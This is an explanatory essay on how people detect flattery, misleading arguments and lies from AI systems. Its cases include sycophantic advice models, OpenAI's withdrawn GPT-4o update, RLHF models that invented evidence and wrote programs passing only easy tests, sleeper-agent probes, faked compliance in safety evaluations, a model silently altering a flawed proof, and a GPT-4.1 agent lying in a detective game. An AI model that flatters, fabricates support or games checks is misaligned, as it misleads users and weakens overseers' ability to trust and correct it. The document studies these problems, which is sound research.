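Participants who thought that a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who thought a person had written it, but it influenced them just as much. A warm tone didn't change how much the replies influenced people either. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, says in Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* that users know these models flatter people but don't realise that the flattery is making them more self-centred and "more morally dogmatic".

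### Approval in neutral wording

Stanford also reports that participants called the approving and disapproving AIs objective equally often, which suggests they couldn't tell when an AI was being overly agreeable.

The preprint's evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. When participants wrote down their impressions of the AI, 7% in the approving condition and 8% in the disapproving condition mentioned objectivity or fairness, so most people didn't comment on it. In the live chats, neither version of the AI was objective, because the researchers had fixed its verdict before the chat began. The finding is better evidence that people overlook a fixed verdict than that they can't tell flattery from honest advice.

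Still, on these figures, a user's statement that her chatbot is objective is almost no evidence that it is. The likelihood ratio is 7 to 8, so her statement would lower the probability of flattery from 10% to about 9%.

Participants in the live chats had more trust in the competence and integrity of the approving version. If trust scores follow a normal distribution, a rough calculation suggests that someone who trusted the AI's integrity more than most did was about 1.2 times as likely to have had the approving version. Like the flatterer's courtesies in Plutarch, a feeling of trust is weak evidence of flattery, though people take it as evidence of honesty.

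An example from Stanford shows how approval can look like analysis. A user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, and asked a model whether this was wrong. The model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

The reply calls the user's behaviour "unconventional", a word for breaking a custom, though the user had told a lie and kept it up for two years. It then suggests a flattering motive that makes the lie sound like a kind of research. The phrase "true dynamics" could come from a counsellor's notes, which makes the reply sound detached. The reply never says that the user was right, but it leaves out the girlfriend's side of the story.

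A fact-checker would also find nothing to correct, since the reply says only "seem to" and the user may really have had that motive. This is close to the paltering in the conspiracy experiments. A better test is to imagine the girlfriend reading the reply. Exploratory analysis found the same omission in the live chats. The approving version mentioned the other person less often than the disapproving one did, and fewer than 10% of its messages considered that person's point of view.

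### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o whose flattery was much easier to spot. In the thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* on OpenAI's forum, one user complained that the model called people "brilliant, visionary, sometimes even divine". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that recent updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to Wccftech's *OpenAI pulls back ChatGPT update after users flag overly sycophantic behavior*. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and started withdrawing it the following Monday.

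OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had done well on the company's standard tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. The update also did well in A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small group of users trying the new version with those of other users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. The company had no sycophancy test in its release process. It released the update because users had reacted well, despite the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

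An A/B test is an aggregate check, but this one measured how much users liked the model, and people tend to like flattery. The update also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. OpenAI believes this helped weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User approval therefore probably helped cause the flattery and also helped the update pass the A/B test.

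Direct inspection revealed the flattery better than the numbers did, because the flattery was crude. Users could also compare responses and see that the model gave everybody the same lavish praise, which probably helped. But the outcry doesn't show that most people recognized the flattery. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so if only one in 10,000 had complained, there would have been 50,000 complaints.

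Withdrawing the update removed the flattery that people had noticed. Cheng and colleagues tested the advice questions on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, well before the update. It approved of the user in 91% of the replies that took a side.

### More flattery or better flattery?

These results show that models flatter people more often than human advisers do, but not that they are better at it. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply, but an AI had written all the replies, and a human flatterer might have gone unnoticed just as easily. To measure the difference in skill, someone would have to hire good human flatterers, as the persuasion researchers hired champion debaters, and test whether recipients catch the humans more often than the AI.

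People can recognise heavy flattery when asked about it. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, showed about 1,000 people AI replies to conflicts, ranging from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". Participants' ratings of sycophancy broadly rose with the intended level. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that models instructed to flatter heavily scored higher on all three of the scale's components.

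Those replies were often obvious from their tone, though, and the questionnaires told people what to look for. Nobody knows how many live-chat participants would have noticed the approving version's bias if asked directly. Some may have missed it because they didn't think to look for it, and a reminder could fix that even if the flattery were very skilful.

Frequent flattery can do plenty of damage even when it isn't especially skillful. Someone who takes every quarrel to a chatbot that almost never objects may never hear the objection that one of their friends, however tactful, would eventually raise.

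### Comparing the model with people

A user sees only the model's reply to her own question, not its replies to other people or what a disinterested person would have told her. Cheng and colleagues had both, so they could detect a pattern that individual users couldn't.

They didn't need many replies, either. A typical model approved in 87% of the cases where it took a side and people approved in 39%, so an approval is 2.2 times as likely from such a model as from a human adviser, and a disapproval is about a fifth as likely. On average, five verdicts from such a model would give a likelihood ratio of about 12 in favor of the model, and fourteen would give a ratio above 1,000.

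This method depends on comparing the AI with the right people. Top-voted comments on Reddit can be brutal, and a friend speaking face to face would probably approve more than 39% of the time, so some of the gap may come from the forum's manners. Cheng and colleagues also warn that their results reflect American norms. They had no human replies to the harmful statements, so the 47% can't be compared with a human rate. The woman with the business plan would have a similar problem, since nobody knows what share of business plans deserves approval.

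The problem gets worse as AI systems improve. If a model praises a bridge design that most engineers would reject, it may be flattering the designer, or it may understand bridges better than they do. A difference from the human baseline is good evidence of flattery only while the people in the baseline can judge the matter at least as well as the model can. That may remain true of advice about quarrels for a long time, because ordinary people know a lot about when someone owes an apology, but it probably won't remain true of engineering and science.

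### When people prefer the flattery

The check also fails if the judges are the people who enjoy the flattery, as in OpenAI's A/B tests. Yu and Rau found that trust was highest at intermediate levels of validation and fell when the replies became extreme. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* reports that people liked the excitement component of sycophancy but disliked the obsequiousness. A company that relied on such ratings would have good reason to remove the grovelling and keep the agreement, leaving flattery more like the reply about the girlfriend.

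However, most of the flattery may arise before developers train models on human ratings. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models at each stage of training. On a measure of social sycophancy, the models scored 41% to 53% after pre-training and 75% to 84% after the next stage, in which developers train a model on sample questions and answers. Training on human preferences, which came next, raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

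This suggests that a company could stop training on user ratings and still end up with a model that flatters, which complicates the usual view that flattery comes from RLHF. Human preferences may still play a part, because developers sometimes take their sample answers from existing models, which may already have learned to please raters. The largest of the three models was also very small by current standards.

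Newer models seem to flatter less in the obvious ways. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own audit gave Claude Opus 5.5 an average sycophancy score of 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5. The company ran about 4,000 investigations of each model. It defined sycophancy as unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition, so the scores depend on what the auditor considers excessive. The scores also don't show whether either model approves of users more often than people would.

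Yu and Rau tested ten recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 20 real conflicts. They had AI evaluators score the replies on a questionnaire about perceived sycophancy, with items such as whether the praise felt exaggerated. This method is useful for finding noticeable flattery, but a reply would still get a good score if its flattery were subtle enough to go unnoticed.

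One item on the questionnaire asks whether the AI would have agreed even if the user had clearly been in the wrong. A user can't tell from a single reply, but an experimenter can check by changing the question. Yang and colleagues describe a similar test using 1,591 pairs of posts from r/AmITheAsshole. Each pair has an original post and a version that retells the quarrel from the other person's side. A model that clears the narrator of blame both times counts as sycophantic.

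The test assumes only that the two people can't both be in the right, so it doesn't need an agreed verdict. That assumption sometimes fails, because some quarrels are nobody's fault and a retelling can change the facts. The test also works only for disputes that have another side to tell. But a flattering model can't pass by wording its answers better, because pleasing both people requires incompatible verdicts. It would have to detect that its answers will be compared, or avoid giving a verdict. The user who pretended to be unemployed could try a version of the test by describing the two years as the girlfriend would and asking the model who was in the wrong.

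## Misleading arguments: wrong answers that human evaluators approve

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that ordinary training on human approval made a model's wrong answers harder for people to reject, while hardly improving its accuracy. Flattery can skew ratings because people partly rate how a reply makes them feel, but the people in this study only wanted the right answer and earned more money when they found it. The researchers describe their study as the first systematic one of this effect. They call it "U-sophistry", with the U for "unintended", because nobody had told the model to mislead anyone.

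### Three rewards

The explanation depends on three ways of scoring an answer. The true reward is whether the answer is correct. Checking this can take several experts with no time limit, which costs too much to do at scale. The human reward is whether one person with limited time judges the answer correct. Even that is too slow for training, so developers use a training proxy, usually a second model trained to predict people's judgments.

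A hurried reader may approve an answer because it is right or because it sounds well supported. The proxy is trained on such readers' judgments, so it rewards both qualities. Training then strengthens whatever raises the score most easily, and a weak model facing a hard question can sound well supported more easily than it can be right. The proxy's score rises while correctness stays about the same. Human approval rises too, because the proxy has the same weaknesses as the people whose judgments it was trained on.

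Reward hacking usually exploits the proxy without fooling people. For example, a model that maximises a crude automatic score for summaries may write barely readable ones that any human reader would reject. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could learn tricks from the proxy that also work on people, whose verdicts it never sees during training.

### The experiment

For the reading task, an evaluator received a passage, a question, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or a little under 4,000 words, so someone reading at 250 words a minute could read about a fifth of one in that time. The 35 evaluators came from the freelancing site Upwork, and most were teachers, writers, editors or college students. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50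 for a wrong one.

For the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could write their own test cases and run the program on them. The ground truth came from a much larger set of tests, 34 per problem on average.

The evaluators judged answers from each model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written them. For training on the reading task, the researchers tried two proxies for human judgment. One was trained on people's judgments of arguments about similar questions, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' answers. For programs, they lacked enough human judgments to train a proxy, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This stand-in was fairly realistic, since evaluators in a pilot study had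 written only 2.4 simple tests per program, and passing the two easiest tests predicted their verdicts better than the program's actual correctness did.

| Task and training proxy | Wrong answers approved, before and after | Verdicts that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
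| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

The middle column is the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct. In the first row, evaluators accepted 41 of every 100 wrong answers before the training and 65 after it. Their verdicts in that row were wrong 58.5% of the time after the training, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

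A rough calculation shows how little their approval was worth by then. If about half of the model's answers were right, the figures imply that evaluators approved about 55% of right answers and 41% of wrong ones before the training, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. Afterwards, they approved about 48% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones, a ratio of about 0.7. Approval had gone from weak evidence that an answer was right to weak evidence that it was wrong. (The ratios hardly change if 40% or 60% of the answers were right. They are still approximate, because the false positive rate covers only questions that both versions got wrong, and the researchers counted "not sure" as a rejection.)

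Evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the model's answers after RLHF as before. On the reading task they used the full three minutes for both versions, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after RLHF. The effect was also widespread, with between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the comparison, making more mistakes with the trained version.

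Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward, which they gave only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the proxies. The problem therefore probably came from the gap between the proxies and the true reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

### How the wrong answers got through

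On the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing. One question asked what redirecting funds towards open-access journals would do, and the trained model supported the wrong answer with official-looking statistics. An evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". About a science-fiction story, the trained model argued that beings called Belphins were aliens, when the right answer was robots, and quoted lines that made them sound alien. The untrained version tried the same thing, but its quotations didn't support its case, and the evaluator noticed.

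The trained model also argued for the same answer throughout, while the untrained version sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which exposed the error. The trained model's mistakes about cause and effect were subtler, so fewer evaluators spotted them.

Evaluators wrote three to five tests each, and the wrong programs often passed all of them. One program passed four such tests but only 26.8% of the full set. It would have passed four tests drawn at random from the full set less than 1% of the time, but people tend to write easy tests first, and the program could handle those. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate parts. They contained fewer of the errors that programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

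All of these tactics have human counterparts. Advocates select their quotations, frauds invent figures, and competent liars keep their stories consistent. A student who revises only the questions that usually come up is doing roughly what the programs did, and phone contracts can hide terms in unreadable text. The evaluators would have recognised each of these vices from a description, but that did not help them much when judging a particular answer, even though the model's skill was far from superhuman.

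The state of mind behind these arguments may have no human counterpart. A sophist usually knows that his argument is bad, but nothing in the experiment shows that the model knew its answers were wrong. Training could have produced the same arguments even if it didn't know.

### A probe that found nothing

That possibility matters for internal checks. Earlier work at Anthropic used a probe on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a certain trigger appeared in its instructions. The probe's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 99.3%. This is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen flawed program a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing would get 50%.

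The original probe compared the model's internal activity on two versions of an exchange in which someone asks the model whether it is a helpful AI and it answers yes or no. Wen and colleagues replaced this comparison with a small neural network, tried many settings and kept the best result. The new probe still worked on the sleeper agent, but it did little or no better than chance on the model that had learned to mislead through ordinary RLHF.

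The sleeper agent may have been an unusually easy target. It wrote bad code only when the trigger was present, so its internal activity could be expected to differ with and without the trigger. A model that represents its wrong program as correct may have no such difference for a probe to detect. Probes for lies, where a model represents the truth but outputs something else, could therefore do better. The failure also involves only one family of probes on small models, so it is weak evidence against internal checks in general. It is much better evidence that success at detecting planted flaws doesn't carry over to flaws that arise on their own.

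### How far the result reaches

Both models had 7 billion parameters, which was small in 2024 and is tiny by current standards. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes. If evaluators approve 65% of wrong answers, a model that is wrong half the time will mislead them with about 33 of every 100 answers, while one that is wrong 5% of the time will mislead them with about three. But a person who has just checked thirty correct answers has less reason to look hard at the next one.

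It is also unclear how much of the passage the model could use in the reading task. The paper's list of training data gives the model's input as the question and answer options, without mentioning the passage, but elsewhere the paper describes the model quoting from it. If the model had to argue largely without the passage, it had little chance of becoming more accurate, and bluffing was one of the few ways left to raise its score. The result would then show only what training on approval does when a model can't do the task, not what RLHF does in general.

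The evaluators worked under time pressure and were not specialists. Wen and colleagues had removed the weakest of them, including people who agreed with the model blindly, so a random sample of the public might have done worse. Experts with more time would surely have done better. But the time limit doesn't explain everything. One of the proxies for the reading task was trained on the judgments of people who assessed arguments without a time limit, and the model trained with it still learned to mislead. The study doesn't show whether help such as a debate between two AI systems would have protected the evaluators.

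*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) studied faked answers, which seem to comply with a harmful request but contain deliberate mistakes. It compared six public model checkpoints from before and after preference training and, unlike the earlier work, found slightly more faking before the training, though the difference could easily be chance. Such faking differs from defending a wrong answer to a question, and so few models could reveal only a large effect. Still, the result suggests that preference training may not make every kind of deception worse.

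### Expert judges of AI-written proofs

Mathematical proofs are a harder test of the claim that better judges would solve the problem, because the judges are specialists, they can take as long as they like, and a proof is supposed to contain everything needed to check it.

In February 2026, OpenAI ran an unreleased model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions the organisers already knew. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that at least five of the proofs are probably correct. OpenAI first thought its proof for problem 2 was likely correct too, but changed its mind within a week after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. For some problems, its researchers had used their own judgment to pick the best of several attempts. Picking the most convincing attempt selects for convincingness, much as a training proxy does, though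 on a far smaller scale.

Experts can also confirm a proof, but checking a single result can take them a lot of work. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved an old conjecture about distances between points in the plane. According to OpenAI, outside mathematicians checked the argument and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

According to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an internal model on 6 October 2026. They covered 372 families of related results, and the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. When most attempts fail, a judge needs a very low false positive rate. If the model solved 400 of the 4,000 problems, a judge who accepted only 5% of the 3,600 failures would still accept 180 wrong solutions. Even if the judge also accepted all 400 correct ones, 31% of the accepted solutions would be wrong.

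The real collection is probably better than that. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports. Within a day, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts and revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). It withdrew the three because an elementary sign error broke the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the error, while Infobae's later article credits outside experts.

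Many of the manuscripts were not persuasive. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin", though the proof may have been correct. Judges who rely on how well an argument reads will reject some correct arguments as well as accept some wrong ones, and with hundreds of manuscripts to assess, they have little choice but to rely on something like that.

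### Proofs that a computer checks

The best reply to all this is that some checks don't depend on how convincing an argument is. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier results. It accepts any valid proof, however ugly, and rejects one in which a sign error leaves a gap in the argument, however confident the surrounding prose.

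When the question is whether a formal statement is true, Lean's check therefore comes very close to the true reward that Wen and colleagues found too expensive to use at scale. To pass it more often, a model has to get better at proving things or find a bug in the checker. The likelihood ratio stays enormous however skilled the model becomes, because persuasion doesn't help it pass. This is a counterexample to the idea that a large enough capability gap defeats every check on familiar vices.

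The check is also fairly fast. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports OpenAI's figures for its solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it.

But Lean checks only what someone has translated into Lean. About 42% of the main results in the 722 manuscripts had a formal proof, according to Infobae's later article. thezvi notes that all three withdrawn manuscripts came from a cluster without Lean proofs. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and he found only one with a Lean check. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have released the checked manuscripts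 first.

### What a checked proof leaves open

Even a proof that Lean accepts needs some human reading. It may rely on an axiom that assumes too much, or on Lean's "sorry" keyword, which lets a step through unproved. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) rules out both before counting a formal proof as a success, and both are easy to search for. It is harder to tell whether the formal statement is the theorem people care about. If a conjecture concerns all even numbers and the Lean version covers only those below a million, Lean will accept a proof that does not settle the conjecture. People have to catch that by reading, but they need to read only the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

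A wrong written proof can still receive a valid certificate, as Bastounis and colleagues show with a school-level example. The theorem is that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. This is true because the expression equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and neither factor can be negative there. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that squared the wrong bracket, giving (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0 instead of 1. When they asked for a Lean version of this argument, Astra corrected the factors without saying so and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only the certificate might conclude that the original argument was sound.

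They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper. One of its lemmas bounds the size of a solution using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean theorem needs five more, so it proves something weaker, and its proof uses a different calculation. Another bound in the paper has a Lean counterpart with a different formula and a different proof. The researchers traced these mismatches through the published code themselves. They also show Astra agreeing with their concerns after prompts that stated them, which would be poor evidence on its own because models readily agree with people.

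They don't claim the written proof is wrong. Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). So the theorem is probably correct, but the paper that people will read and learn from still needs ordinary refereeing.

An AI system that formalises a proof keeps revising its Lean code until Lean accepts it. If the written argument has a hole, the system can succeed only by departing from it. Acceptance by Lean is therefore an excellent measure of whether the theorem is true but a poor proxy for whether the written argument is right. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop),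 which no algorithm can solve. This is a worst-case result, so two people comparing one lemma with its Lean version can still find a mismatch, as they did here, though they describe the work as "delicate and highly time consuming".

A certificate also doesn't show where a result came from. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that it had instead found existing papers that solved them. The proofs could all have been correct, so checking them might not have exposed the mistake. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, spotted it because he knew that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Similarly, Sutherland told Scientific American that people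 should treat OpenAI's claims about solving problems with a single prompt to a single agent as unverified until others can use the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

Outside mathematics and parts of computing, people usually have no formal statement to check. Nobody can express what a magazine writer was implying as a Lean theorem. Wen and colleagues still had reliable answers to questions of that kind, because three to five people had worked each one out from the passage, without a time limit and without seeing the model's argument. Like a formal check, this method is unaffected by how persuasive the argument is. It takes about as much work as doing the task without AI, and it works only while people can do the task.

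## Lying: from bluffing in poker to language models

Some lies leave the listener nothing to check. When a card player bets as if he held a strong hand, or an AI system claims to have no hidden aims, nobody can work out the right answer from a passage, as Wen and colleagues' experts did for the reading task. The listener has to judge the statement itself or find some way to look behind it. Poker is a good place to compare these two approaches, because for one simple kind of bluff people can calculate the best possible lie exactly. (Bluffing isn't a vice at a poker table, where everyone has agreed to it, but it takes much the same skill as lying does elsewhere.)

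### The best possible bluff

Two players have each put $50 into the pot. One, the bettor, draws a card that is certain either to win or to lose, and only he knows which. He can check, in which case the better hand takes the pot, or he can bet another $100. If he bets, the other player can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the $100, and then the better hand takes everything. Ferguson and Ferguson, in *The Endgame in Poker*, call this "Basic Endgame" and show that it closely matches some situations in the last round of real games.

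The bettor should always bet a winning card, since he can't lose by it. The hard part is deciding how often to bet a worthless one. Call the pot P, the bet B, and the share of his bets that are bluffs x. A caller who folds gains nothing further. If she calls, she wins P + B when he is bluffing and loses B when he isn't, so her average gain from calling is:

> x(P + B) − (1 − x)B

If this is above zero she should always call, and if it is below zero she should always fold. Setting it to exactly zero gives:

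> x = B / (P + 2B)

With a pot of $100 and a bet of $100, x, the share of bets that are bluffs, is 100/300, or one third. Over three such bets, a caller wins $200 once and loses $100 twice, so she ends up with the same amount as if she had folded every time. Smaller bets support fewer bluffs. In an example from the poker magazine Card Player, a player betting half the pot should be bluffing a quarter of the time.

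The table shows why the bettor wants her to be indifferent. It gives his average winnings per hand when half of his cards are winners.

| What he does with worthless cards | She always folds | She always calls | She can see his card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | $0 | $50 | $0 |
| Bluffs with half of them | $25 | $25 | −$25 |
| Always bluffs | $50 | $0 | −$50 |

In the middle row, he bets one worthless card for every two winning ones, so one third of his bets are bluffs, as in the formula. If he never bluffs, a caller who knows his habits can keep his average winnings at zero by always folding, and if he always bluffs, she can do the same by always calling. With the middle plan, he averages $25 a hand whether she calls or folds. Her best plan is to call half the time, which stops him from averaging more than $25 by changing how often he bluffs.

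He bets every winning card and half of the worthless ones, so a bet lowers the probability that his card is worthless from 50% to 33%. At 33%, calling and folding are equally good. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example likewise left the judge exactly at her threshold for conviction. The caller can't do better because the bettor's bluffs are indistinguishable from his honest bets.

Even if she had counted thousands of his hands and learned that exactly one bet in three is a bluff, she would gain nothing on the next bet. With an aggregate check, she can therefore learn how often he bluffs, but not whether a particular bet is a bluff. She can also run an outcome check by calling, which forces him to show his card, but two times out of three the call costs her $100.

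If she can see his card, she folds whenever he has a winning card and calls every bluff. As long as he doesn't know she is looking, his profit of $25 a hand becomes a loss of $25. Ferguson and Ferguson mention that someone at a casino in California did this, watching the cards through a hole in the ceiling and passing the information to a player. They also discuss "tells", the hesitations and nervous habits that give away a player's hand. A player can't correct for his tells because he doesn't know he has them.

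### Pluribus

Full poker is too big to solve like this, but in 2019 a program called Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of the game. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* describes how it learned by playing against copies of itself, starting with random moves and gradually shifting towards moves that would have won more. It saw no human hands during training, so its bluffing can't have come from imitating people. Bluffing is part of playing poker well, and a system rewarded for winning will tend to learn it.

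Pluribus also keeps its bets from revealing its cards. Before it acts, it works out how it would play every hand it could be holding at that point, balances its play across all of them, and then makes the move for the hand it has. If it made large bets only with excellent cards, its opponents would learn to fold, so it sometimes bets large with weaker hands too.

Thirteen professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker played Pluribus, five at a time, for 10,000 hands over 12 days. Pluribus won an average of 4.8 big blinds (a big blind is one of the forced bets that start each hand) per hundred hands. Brown and Sandholm consider this a very high rate against such players, but the standard error was 2.5, so the true margin is uncertain. Carnegie Mellon University developed Pluribus with Facebook, and the university's announcement includes a video of the program winning with a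 massive bluff.

Those professionals knew as much about bluffing as anyone. Every player, including Pluribus, kept the same alias throughout, so the professionals could study its habits, and it never adapted to theirs. Its results stayed fairly steady over the 12 days, which suggests that nobody found a weakness to exploit. Chris Ferguson, who co-wrote the endgame paper, played another 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. He finished behind, although that could have been bad luck.

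With more than two players, no theorem guarantees that a strategy like this is unbeatable, so the evidence for Pluribus's skill is its playing record. Poker players also hide only one simple kind of fact, their cards, and have very few moves to choose from. Someone who lies in words has to say much more, which gives the listener more chances to notice something wrong.

### Catching human liars

People are nevertheless bad at noticing lies. The usual estimate is that they tell lies from truths with about 54% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2006 review by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo for this figure. If people judge lies and truths equally well, a verdict of "lie" has a likelihood ratio of only 1.17, meaning that it is 1.17 times as likely for a lie as for a truth.

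Police officers and others who often deal with liars are not significantly better than other people at detecting lies, according to research reviewed in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025). One explanation is that people assume honesty by default, because most statements are honest and a few prolific liars tell most of the lies. They become suspicious only when something prompts them to, such as a warning from someone else, or an inconsistency or obvious motive, which a skilled liar avoids revealing.

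Evidence-based methods raise the accuracy of lie detection to around 70%. Some make the interview mentally harder, since a liar already has more to keep track of than an honest person and may slip. Others count the details in a statement, especially verifiable ones, which liars tend to avoid.

Most of these methods rely on lying being harder for people than telling the truth. Early computer-based detectors measured how people moved a mouse or typed while they answered, since lying takes time. There is no obvious reason why lying should be harder for a language model in the same way. It can write an invented date as quickly as a real one, and it doesn't get nervous. A listener can still look up the date, but that is an outcome check, which doesn't depend on her judgment of how the statement sounds.

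Software detects lies somewhat better than unaided people do. In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) combined results from 3,653 text classifiers and estimated their average accuracy at 74.4%. Trained people who score statements by hand reach about 70%, so Loconte and colleagues suspect a ceiling of 70% to 75%. Newer technology has not exceeded it, and classifiers built on large language models did slightly worse than simple statistical ones after adjustment for other differences between studies.

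Even the 74.4% may overstate how well the software works. Only about 12% of the research reports used statements that someone could fully verify. In many others, researchers told people to lie or tell the truth and assumed they had obeyed, or relied on someone's opinion about who was lying. Developers tested only about a quarter of the classifiers on a separate dataset, and those did worse on average. The most common material was fake reviews, and a method that detects invented praise for a hotel may not help much in a police interview.

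An accuracy of 74.4% would also be a poor basis for accusing anyone when lies are rare. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 statements are lies and the classifier is equally accurate on lies and truths. It would flag about 37 of the lies but also about 243 honest statements, so only 13% of the statements it flagged would be lies.

Using language models as judges doesn't solve this problem either. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) had four models assess 700 statements by people, with and without access to the main academic works behind seven theories of deception. Accuracy was 54.5% with the reading and 54.6% without it. Like the woman with the business plan, the models became more or less suspicious without getting better at detecting lies. They judged 88% of statements true when using a theory that people are mostly honest, but only 32% when using one based on verifiable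 details.

Markowitz and Levine say the two best ways to detect deception are evidence and confessions, neither of which was available in their test. Both come from outside the statement being judged. For example, a fraud investigator usually learns more from bank records than from watching the suspect's face.

People may also ignore a good detector. In the experiment by Loconte and colleagues, 373 participants saw verdicts that supposedly came from an AI system and then made their own judgments. They followed a system that was right 89% of the time more than one that was right 54% of the time. But the more confident the system was, the further their judgments moved away from its verdict, especially when the verdict was "lie". This was partly because they overrated their own ability. People may also find it socially costly to accuse someone, which would make them reluctant to accept a machine's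 accusation. In an earlier study that Loconte and colleagues describe, a classifier was right 69% of the time on its own, but accuracy fell to about chance when people could adjust or overrule it.

### Questioning a language model that lies

All of those liars were human. Researchers have rarely asked people to catch a language model lying by talking to it. In much of the work on lying by AI, models deceive one another, often in party games such as Mafia. One exception is *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a detective game the researchers ran for three days at a science festival in Italy.

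Each player acted as a detective and questioned two AI agents, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, about an incident such as an offensive email sent from a festival's account. The researchers told one agent to answer truthfully and allowed the other to lie. They told both that the detective would permanently shut off whichever one seemed guilty. The player could ask each agent up to four questions and then had to choose between them. Players picked the liar in 235 of 415 completed games, or 56.6%, only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance.

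Common questioning strategies didn't improve their results, and neither did asking more questions. About 65% of players asked both agents much the same questions, which made no clear difference. Accuracy was 53% when players asked about specific facts, such as access logs, and 60% when they didn't. It was 51% when they accused an agent outright, and 60% when they didn't. An accusation gives the liar a chance to deny everything convincingly, but players who were already confused may also have been more likely to make one.

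The lying agent still had tells. It asked the detective a question in return about three times as often as the honest agent, used hedging words such as "perhaps" in 30% of its replies instead of 17%, and wrote slightly shorter answers. A simple statistical model that used only these features and the number of ellipses identified the liar in 75.6% of games. Picking the agent that wrote fewer words would have worked in 60.8% of games, also better than the players did.

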